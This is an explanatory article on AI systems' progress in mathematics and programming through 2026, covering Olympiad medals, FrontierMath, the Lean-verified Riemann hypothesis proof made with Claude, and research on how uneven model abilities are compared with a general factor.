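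The mathematical milestones came up to a few decades earlier than forecast, while the catapult game *Angry Birds* and laundry were late. This pattern resembles Moravec's paradox, though the table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A three-year forecast can be at most three years too pessimistic, and nobody can yet know whether a forecast for 2050 was too optimistic. These limits can't explain the whole contrast, because the mathematical successes did happen.

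The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a machine to match the best Putnam entrants at about the same time as one could work as a surgeon, in 2053. They may have assumed that a machine good enough at mathematics would also be good at most other things, so nearly all of these abilities would arrive together.

### Olympiad medals

The Olympiad is a contest for high-school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two specialized programs from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved three others.

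AlphaProof treats a proof as a game. It writes in Lean, a programming language for expressing proofs precisely enough that software can check them. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a step in Lean, and the player wins when nothing remains. DeepMind could therefore use much the same method as for AlphaZero. The program searched for proofs of millions of problems, and training made it more likely to choose the steps that had worked. During the contest, it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

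Lean supplied the exact rules and undisputed winner that AlphaZero's method needs, which made the transfer possible.

The specialized programs had help and extra time that students did not. People translated the problems into Lean, and one solution took three days. A year later, general language models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit.

| Year | System | Kind | Problems solved | Standard |
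|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialized | 4 of 6 | Silver, one point below gold |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google) | General | 5 of 6 | Gold |
| 2025 | Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | General | 5 of 6 | Gold |
| 2025 | Aristotle (Harmonic) | Specialized | 5 of 6 | Gold |

The Olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, and OpenAI hired three former medalists to grade its own. Aristotle's proofs were in Lean, so software could check them. None of the systems solved the sixth problem, but a few students did, including five who got full marks.

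### From contest problems to research

A contest problem has a known solution that a clever student can find in about 90 minutes. Epoch AI designed its FrontierMath test to be closer to research. The hardest level, Tier 4, had 50 problems when Epoch released it in July 2025, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the level saturated.

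Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But if Tier 4 was about as faulty as the rest, a perfect solver would still have scored at least 58% in 2025, so the errors explain little of the original 5% score. A more serious limitation is that only the final answer is graded, so a model can sometimes get credit for a number it found from a pattern it cannot prove.

Open problems do not have this weakness, because someone has to check the argument. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left at least a thousand, some famous and others barely examined. In late 2025 Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved number 124 alone and verified its proof in Lean. 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, was impressed by the lack of human help. But Bloom found the solution short and relatively easy, and thought it might have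 been in the training data. Tao considered such problems among the easiest targets.

The same article treats the result as an embarrassment for Emily Riehl, a mathematician who had just written that AI was a long way from tackling the problems she studied. This seems unfair, since solving a neglected problem with a short solution is weak evidence that AI could solve hers, though her argument would have been harder to make a year later.

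In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, Tao predicted that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and solve conjectures by the thousand, including a few high-profile ones. The next year went roughly like this:

- **May 2026.** OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI calls it the first somewhat famous problem to fall to such a model.
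- **July 2026.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, about when a map defined by polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. Several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.
- **September 2026.** OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and followed a route that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already exploring.
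- **October 2026.** OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model that it had not released.

Reporters disagree about how many results the manuscripts contain. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Understanding AI gives 706, while Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta counted 377, most of them from a single prompt. On either count, Tao's forecast was coming true within a year. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and the rest deserve more caution until someone has worked through them.

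OpenAI's October announcements included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers grow. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected their distribution to the zeta function,

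ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum converges when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other values of *s*. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x stays about as close to a smooth estimate as it possibly could. For any x from 2,657 upwards, the two must differ by less than (√x · ln x) / (8π). At a million, this limit is about 550. The estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. Anyone can check a single case like this, but the hypothesis implies the limit holds for every larger x too.

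In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. It had tried 650 ideas that failed. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it does not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

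James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the actual hypothesis. Even a result of 100% would allow exceptions, as long as they made up a vanishing share of the infinitely many zeros. Maynard was talking about those approaches and was not predicting that the problem would remain unsolved. The proof announced three months later seems to have started from a different idea.

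### The announcement and the human share

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge wrote in a short note on his website that he believed he had, "working with Claude", discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also claimed to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a mathematical paper.

He says he chose the approach. He had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and then guided Claude to a corresponding situation in the real problem. The simplified setting concerned Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which certain functions replace whole numbers. The argument relies on functions that are zero many times over at the same point, a property with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

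Alpöge wrote that Claude's most striking contribution was to propose a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which would do part of that work. The chain would have √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Claude also supplied much of the technical knowledge. Alpöge admitted he had "little mastery" of one of the central subjects and warned that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense.

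Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the rough idea as constructing objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and has an absolute value below 1,000 must be zero. The actual objects are far more complicated, but the proof gets its estimates from a similar conflict between divisibility and size.

Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes at length. The comparison fits Alpöge's note, but the note is also the main evidence for it. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he published the note the day after the company's shares began trading. He denied that the timing was cynical. All this is a reason for caution about exactly how much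 Claude did, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

### How people checked the proof

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. Lean's kernel, a small part of the software, checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

This leaves four ways for a Lean proof to mislead people, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed eight days before the announcement. The formal statement might not match the real problem, the code might not compile, it might prove something slightly different, or it might exploit a bug in the kernel. The day after Alpöge's note, volunteers had dealt with all four, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

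1. **The statement.** They used one that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that experts in number theory had vetted.
2. **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file.
3. **The theorem proved.** Someone wrote a separate file with only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same. One of them, comparator, also lets its user list the axioms that a proof may use, as Lean's package site explains.
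4. **The kernel.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can never accept a false one.

The last check matters because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language.

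In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check run on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled. The theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a shorter version, written by Claude, of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it proves the same results and that Rubinstein found no errors in it either. Sernau said that some parts needed completely new arguments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. An undetected flaw would therefore have to be present in two rather different texts and get past several checkers.

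Press reports were not reliable enough to use alone. Several repeated the claim that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge said three days later that the claim had been a joke.

### What mathematicians still have to do

The checks show that the hypothesis follows from the axioms, but not why. No mathematician had read the entire shortened proof when Anthropic released it. Maynard had said he was 98 or 99% certain before the community finished its checks, and he later said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

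Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The central inequality in the guide's second version still depends on thirteen hypotheses that are stated but not proved. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI. By December 1, nobody had independently reviewed either of these accounts in full, but no one had documented a serious error in Alpöge's proof.

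The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) refers to a proof that "had been found and formally verified" and adds that the path to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The Riemann hypothesis has a proof that is almost certainly correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand it well enough to accept it in their usual way. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released a rival draft of about 940 pages on the same day as the proof, after almost twelve years of work without AI. Masullo says his draft is unfit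 for submission.

### Programming

In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. It could write simple programs such as the sorting routine in the 2016 survey. DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in 2022, learned almost entirely from code and performed about as well as the average entrant in online programming contests.

AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each problem, more than a person could write in a lifetime. It ran them on the few examples in the problem statement, discarded the roughly 99% that failed, grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted at most ten.

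In September 2025, general models from OpenAI solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best student team solved eleven.

Most software is much longer than the programs written in contests. The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, is a better indication of what AI could do with large programs in 2026. It involved 535,496 lines and took 11 days, which is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a programmer could read. However, a port has an unusually clear goal, because the old program already determines what the new one should do, far more precisely than most customers can describe what they want.

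Shortening the Riemann proof was also a programming feat of this kind. Volunteers had tried to remove the unused parts automatically, but they cut only about 8% of the code and the result did not compile. Sernau and Claude removed more than 99%. They could make drastic changes because they could check immediately in Lean whether the theorem still followed.

### Marcus and Davis's list

In May 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Gary Marcus offered him a bet of $100,000. Marcus and Ernest Davis drew up five things that they thought AI would be unable to do in 2029. If AI managed at least three, Marcus would lose. Musk never took the bet, but the conditions are unusually specific:

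| Task | Conditions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives | Possibly met |
| Novel | Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, characters and motives that go beyond the literal text | Probably close |
| Cooking | Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Unmet |
| Code | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines without bugs, from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert, and not by gluing together existing libraries | Partly met |
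| Proofs | Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify | Nearly met |

Models can take in a whole novel or several hours of video, so the hard part of the first two tasks is doing them "accurately" and "reliably". In 2024, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues tested models' accuracy on novels by asking people who had read recent ones to write pairs of similar statements, one true and one false. A model scored only if it judged both correctly. The best model managed about 56% of pairs, well short of reliable. Models have improved a great deal since, but a fluent answer about a famous film is still weak evidence that a model can do the task, because it may have read a plot summary.

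Cooking is easy to judge, because household robots are still far from doing it in an arbitrary kitchen.

The Bun port was more than 50 times as long as the code task requires, but it started from an existing program instead of a description in ordinary language, and working code can still contain bugs. The 17 million lines of Lean come closer to being bug-free because Lean's kernel checked them. But they didn't come from a non-expert's description either, since few people other than Alpöge could have asked for them.

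Of Marcus and Davis's predictions, the one about converting arbitrary proofs looks most likely to fail. In late 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to convert Tao's proof about another Erdős problem into Lean in two or three hours. The Riemann project then required converting much larger bodies of published number theory that Mathlib lacked. Handling arbitrary proofs is still demanding, since they include published proofs that are wrong and arguments that depend on pictures. But it would be surprising if AI still could not do this by 2029.

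Requiring AI to do three of the five tasks was a sensible precaution. Aristotle, a specialized prover, can do much of the proof task, so that task alone could never have been good evidence of AGI. But AI could meet the requirement without cooking, the only one of the five tasks that cannot be done on a computer.

### Why both fields suit automatic rewards

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a numerical answer is correct. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, and two attempts end with the correct answer, 204. The checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in the others less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Nobody has to read the attempts or know how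 to solve the problem.

A company can check a model's mathematics or code millions of times during training, because the checks are cheap and consistent. In translation, even professional annotators often disagree about which version is better, so a model learns much more slowly from their judgments, and each judgment costs money.

Checks also help after training. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 500 independent attempts give it a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. The extra attempts are only useful if something can pick out a good one, and a task like wedding planning has no filter comparable to a proof check. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, says that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only those that pass the check survive.

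Some checks are stricter than others. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a program can pass a dozen tests and fail the next one. Faulty reasoning is much less likely to get past Lean, but Lean verifies only the statement it is given. If a careless definition of "prime" includes 9, Lean will still certify theorems that use that definition.

People disagree about how widely this method will work. Yudkowsky thinks it should extend to anything that "you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability will not generalize far beyond mathematics and coding, which would leave models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but not to plan a wedding. That failure would not count against Yudkowsky's claim, because planning a wedding is hard to test.

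### Whether these tasks need general intelligence

Solving mathematics contest problems does not require general intelligence. AlphaProof could only prove statements in Lean, but in 2024 it solved three Olympiad problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Specialized provers reached the gold-medal standard a year later. Programming contests do not require general intelligence either, at least at an average level, which AlphaCode reached although it could only write programs. Shapiro's view that problem solving is AI-complete can still hold only if it means solving problems of every kind.

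Even proving something new was never a good test of general intelligence. In 1996 EQP, a program that could only search for proofs, took about eight days to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

The system that did research on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis, however, was a broad one, and it worked with Alpöge, a mathematician who had prepared for the problem since his student days. At most, a broad system has done a task that was said to require general intelligence. A strict defender of that prediction could say that no machine has done it, because Alpöge chose the direction. The same is true of large software projects, where the successful systems have been general models working for people who knew what they wanted.

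There is good reason to doubt that breadth was essential, though. Claude mostly needed number theory, and knowledge of tax law or cookery is very unlikely to have helped. A prover trained only on mathematics might have done as well with the same guidance. But Alpöge directed Claude in ordinary language, through analogies and half-formed ideas, and a program that reads only Lean could not have followed him.

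The most demanding mathematical task in the 2016 survey was to choose theorems as well as prove them, routinely and without help. OpenAI's manuscripts show that a model can produce many proofs from a single prompt. Checking automatically whether a result deserves a place in a top journal is harder than checking a proof, and mathematicians often disagree about which results do.

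## How uneven general-purpose models are, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026 a general-purpose model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but no model could control a robot well enough to cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. Researchers call this kind of unevenness, which does not match what people find easy or hard, "jaggedness".

However, when researchers compare many models on many tests, a model that does well on one test usually does well on most of the others, as if ability were a single quantity that some models have more of. This seems to conflict with the finding that models are uneven, and the conflict affects how much a model's success at one task can tell us about its ability at another.

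### The consultants' experiment

The term "jagged" for AI's uneven abilities comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as difficult.

In one experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked either without AI or with GPT-4, and some of those with GPT-4 also got a short introduction to writing prompts. One set of 18 tasks, such as proposing a new shoe and planning its launch, was well within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and the quality of their work was more than 40% higher. Those who had started below the average improved by 43%, and those above it by 17%.

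The researchers chose another task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to analyze a company's business from a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the spreadsheet was misleading to anyone who did not read the notes carefully. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

The experiment measured people working with a model, not the model alone. A consultant who ignored GPT-4's bad advice would have lost little, so the 19 points reflect how readily people trusted it where it was weak. The researchers chose the task deliberately, so the result does not show how often a consultant would meet one like it. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) says the study did not appear in a journal until March 2026. By then GPT-4 was three years old, and later models could do much that it could not.

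Other people soon extended the term. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024, and Ethan Mollick, who had worked on the consultant study, later wrote of "Jagged AGI". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) covers unevenness on a much smaller scale, where a model answers one question correctly but confidently gives a wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A user who cannot tell the two questions apart may find such a model hard to use even if it is accurate on average.

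*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) lists further uses of the idea of jaggedness, including larger models that do worse on certain tests and models that become less accurate when they reason for longer. These may have little in common. Differences between one system's abilities, such as mathematics and memory, are what matter for claims about general intelligence.

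### How to extract a general factor

Psychologists have looked for a general factor in people's test scores since Charles Spearman did so in 1904. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The same calculation works for AI models. Here are invented scores for four models on two tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average | Mathematics minus average |
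|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 65 | +5 |

1. Subtract each test's mean, which is 50 for both. The mathematics scores become −10, −10, 0 and +20, and the coding scores −20, 0, +10 and +10. The squares of these eight numbers add up to 1,200, which is the total variation.
2. Describe each model with one number instead of two. The best choice here is the average. The four averages differ from 50 by −15, −5, +5 and +15. Their squares, counted once for each test, add up to 1,000.
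3. Divide 1,000 by 1,200. The single number accounts for 83% of the variation. The other 17% comes from the last column, since A and D are slightly better at mathematics than their averages suggest, and B and C at coding.

Principal component analysis does this for any number of tests. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation, then the sum uncorrelated with the first that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but it sets aside variation peculiar to one test and lets the researcher divide the shared variation among several factors in whichever way is easiest to interpret.

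The first component's share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. With *n* tests and a correlation of *r* between every pair, the share is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. In the example *r* is 0.67, which gives 83% again. If the correlations differ, using their average as *r* gives the smallest share the first component can have.

### One dimension or three

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed the published scores of 29 language models. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next words of a text), and concluded that the models' abilities "are not monolithic".

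Studies with more models have mostly found one dominant dimension. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used models from 21 families, each a group of models of different sizes from one developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used newer and more varied tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the most models.

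| Study | Models | Tests | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component, about 97% by three |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later in a set of 39 | About half by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |

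The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Burnell and colleagues' data also contain a fairly strong general factor. The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so a first principal component would have accounted for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27, or 58%, of the variation. Their method divided this shared variation among three factors, but those factors were correlated, and larger models tended to do better on all three.

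The three factors were still useful. Models given instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, and a single score would have hidden this. But 29 models are few for such an analysis, many came from the same companies, and the researchers described the fit of their three-factor solution as somewhat poor.

The percentages in the table are shares of the variation on the tests each study included, so they also depend heavily on the choice of tests. Ruan and colleagues used eight written tests of the kinds that developers commonly ran in 2024, such as school mathematics, short programs and general knowledge. Epoch AI's set included operating a computer, interpreting video and playing a factory-building game, which may be why the first component accounted for less of the variation there.

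Ruan and colleagues used their components to predict, from models weaker than GPT-3.5, how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require acting over many steps. Because the components could predict results on a new kind of task, they do more than summarize known scores. Within each model family, the first component also rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used in training.

Model size could also explain the correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that studies like these mistake the size of a model for one of its capabilities. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size would correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14, because older children know more words and have bigger feet, but this wouldn't show that the two depend on a common ability.

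Release dates can have the same effect. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would probably give weaker correlations.

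Epoch's analysis also found a weak second component, barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at office work and operating computers, but relatively bad at interpreting video and very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

### Scores for ten abilities

A general factor ranks models but does not show what any of them can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' abilities against a human standard. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this precise, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses. They adapted human tests for ten of these abilities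 and gave each ability 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
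| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total doubled in about two years, but the gains were very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, which meant the level of an educated adult, not of a research mathematician. But it got zero for storing new memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story it encountered earlier. A system could also score 100% without being able to fold a shirt, because the framework leaves out physical skills.

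The equal weights are hard to defend. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still earns 9 points from speed, and asks whether a system that can retain nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with averages that penalize low scores more heavily. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on four parts of working memory, for an ordinary average of about 44. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is 0. The paper reports it as 1.9, evidently because it treats a zero as a very small number.

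Multiplying seems too harsh as a general rule. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he could not live independently. Whether a weakness should cancel a strength depends on the job. A translator can work on a new text without remembering yesterday's, but a manager needs to remember yesterday's meeting.

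It is also unclear what a score of zero for memory covers. Reynolds says models "fake persistence" by taking in very long texts or looking things up in outside records. But people rely on notebooks too, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on whether its harness kept its earlier reasoning. A product built around a model could have a useful memory even if the model alone has none.

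### Six systems with a similar profile

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compared the capability profiles of AI systems. They gathered 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate the level each question required in 18 abilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (a level few people reach). The two models' ratings differed so much for two abilities that the researchers dropped those two. They merged the other sixteen into eight, because questions that required one ability often required others too.

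The researchers then estimated each system's level in each ability from the questions it got right and wrong. For each question, they subtracted the demand on each ability from the system's level in that ability. Suppose a system has a level of 4 in language and 0.3 in object permanence, which is keeping track of objects that are out of sight. If a question demands 2 of language and 3 of object permanence, the system has 2 to spare in language and falls short by 2.7 in object permanence. An ordinary average of the two differences is −0.35. The researchers' formula gives more weight to the weakest ability, so the result is about −2.0 and the estimated chance of a correct answer is much lower.

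They tested six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, and found "a remarkably similar profile shape". The averages were:

| Ability | Average estimated level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social understanding | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% |
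| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

Scores varied less between systems than between abilities. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 4.25 in planning, while the next best system scored 2.37. Strong and weak systems scored about the same in knowledge and language.

The low points of the profile are less certain than they appear in the table. Systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that needed factual knowledge and 56.8% of those that needed instrumental reasoning, yet their estimated levels for the two abilities are 5.59 and 1.22. Nearly all the questions needed both, so the difference between the levels depends on how well the statistical model separates the two abilities. In a test on 20 simulated systems, the method recovered the shapes of the profiles well, but those systems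 followed the same assumptions as the method.

The eight abilities also have no common unit. If the two raters underestimated how hard the questions about hidden objects were, every system would look weak on that ability, and this error would make the systems' profiles look more alike. Giving the same questions to people would help to settle this, because people would also look weak on that ability if the ratings were too low. The researchers suggest extending the method to people but had not yet done so. Three of the six systems were also small or cheap OpenAI models, well behind that company's best in 2026.

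Mathur and colleagues found more variety between companies on a narrower question. They asked 30 versions of 19 models to answer scientific questions with as many different ideas as possible, and compared the counts with results from a similar test on general questions. The correlation was 0.76, so about 42% of the variation in one test was not explained by the other. OpenAI's models did relatively better on general questions and Anthropic's on scientific ones.

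They also found that stronger models were more uneven from question to question. This is partly because a model that averages two ideas per question can fall at most two below its average, while one that averages 30 can fall much further.

### Abilities that the usual tests miss

The studies of general factors rely on tests that developers already use, so they could miss an ability that nobody tests. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that existing tests do miss some abilities. They use "dark matter" for mental functions that shape behavior but leave few traces in the text and images people produce. They think models are uneven because training on such data teaches these functions badly. These functions include monitoring one's own thinking, changing strategy when a rule changes, learning throughout life, guessing new explanations, and understanding other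 people's minds and feelings.

Researchers examined the 37 benchmarks that accompanied the launches of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 sorted them into three tiers by how far AI research had mastered the functions they test. Almost all fell in the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning. Only ARC-AGI-2 and a customer service test clearly belonged to the least explored tier. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

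Mineault and colleagues also asked three leading models, ten times each, to write an app for practicing three chess endgames in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces but could not reliably complete the task, most often because they chose invalid positions. In one position, Black was already in check on White's turn. The models could have checked the positions with chess software that the app already used. In a separate session, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, kept the same failing strategy despite repeated feedback.

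This shows how odd a model's mistakes can be, but it is only one task, and the researchers expected later models to fix it. One of their broader examples was soon out of date. The August 2026 version of the paper contrasts people, who work out unfamiliar rules quickly, with models that struggle on the ARC tests, but GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 a month later.

Mineault and colleagues' analysis of long tasks may hold up longer. The research group METR measures how the success rate of AI models on software tasks falls as the tasks get longer. If the risk of a fatal error were the same at every moment, a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, of ten-hour tasks. The curve Mineault and colleagues fitted to models since GPT-4 gives about 4%, and their curve for people gives about 20%. People seem better than models at noticing and fixing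 errors before those errors ruin a long task.

The human curve depends on only two numbers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the models' curve kept roughly the same shape from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that models stayed uneven in much the same way even as the length of task they could complete with a 50% success rate grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours.

### How both findings can be true

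The example with four models shows why such improvement is compatible with a strong general factor. If the coding test had been harder and every model had scored 30 points lower on it, the coding scores would be 0, 20, 30 and 30, and all four models would be much better at mathematics than at coding. The general factor would still account for 83% of the variation, because the calculation begins by subtracting each test's mean, which removes the 30-point drop.

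A general factor therefore describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes differences between tasks within one model. If every model has the same strengths and weaknesses, as Prunty and colleagues found for their six models, one number can rank them all even if each is very jagged. Factor analysis can only detect jaggedness that varies from model to model, such as Claudiness.

Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities that someone has. Abilities can be strongly correlated even when their range is narrow. If 50 programs that can only play chess took separate tests of openings, middlegames and endgames, one factor would probably account for most of the variation in their scores, because the stronger programs would do better on all three tests.

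This limits what the factor studies imply about claims that a task needs general intelligence. The studies covered only language models, most of which are broad. They suggest that a language model that is better than its rivals at mathematics is probably better at coding too. They did not test whether a program could do mathematics and nothing else, and AlphaProof was already such a program.

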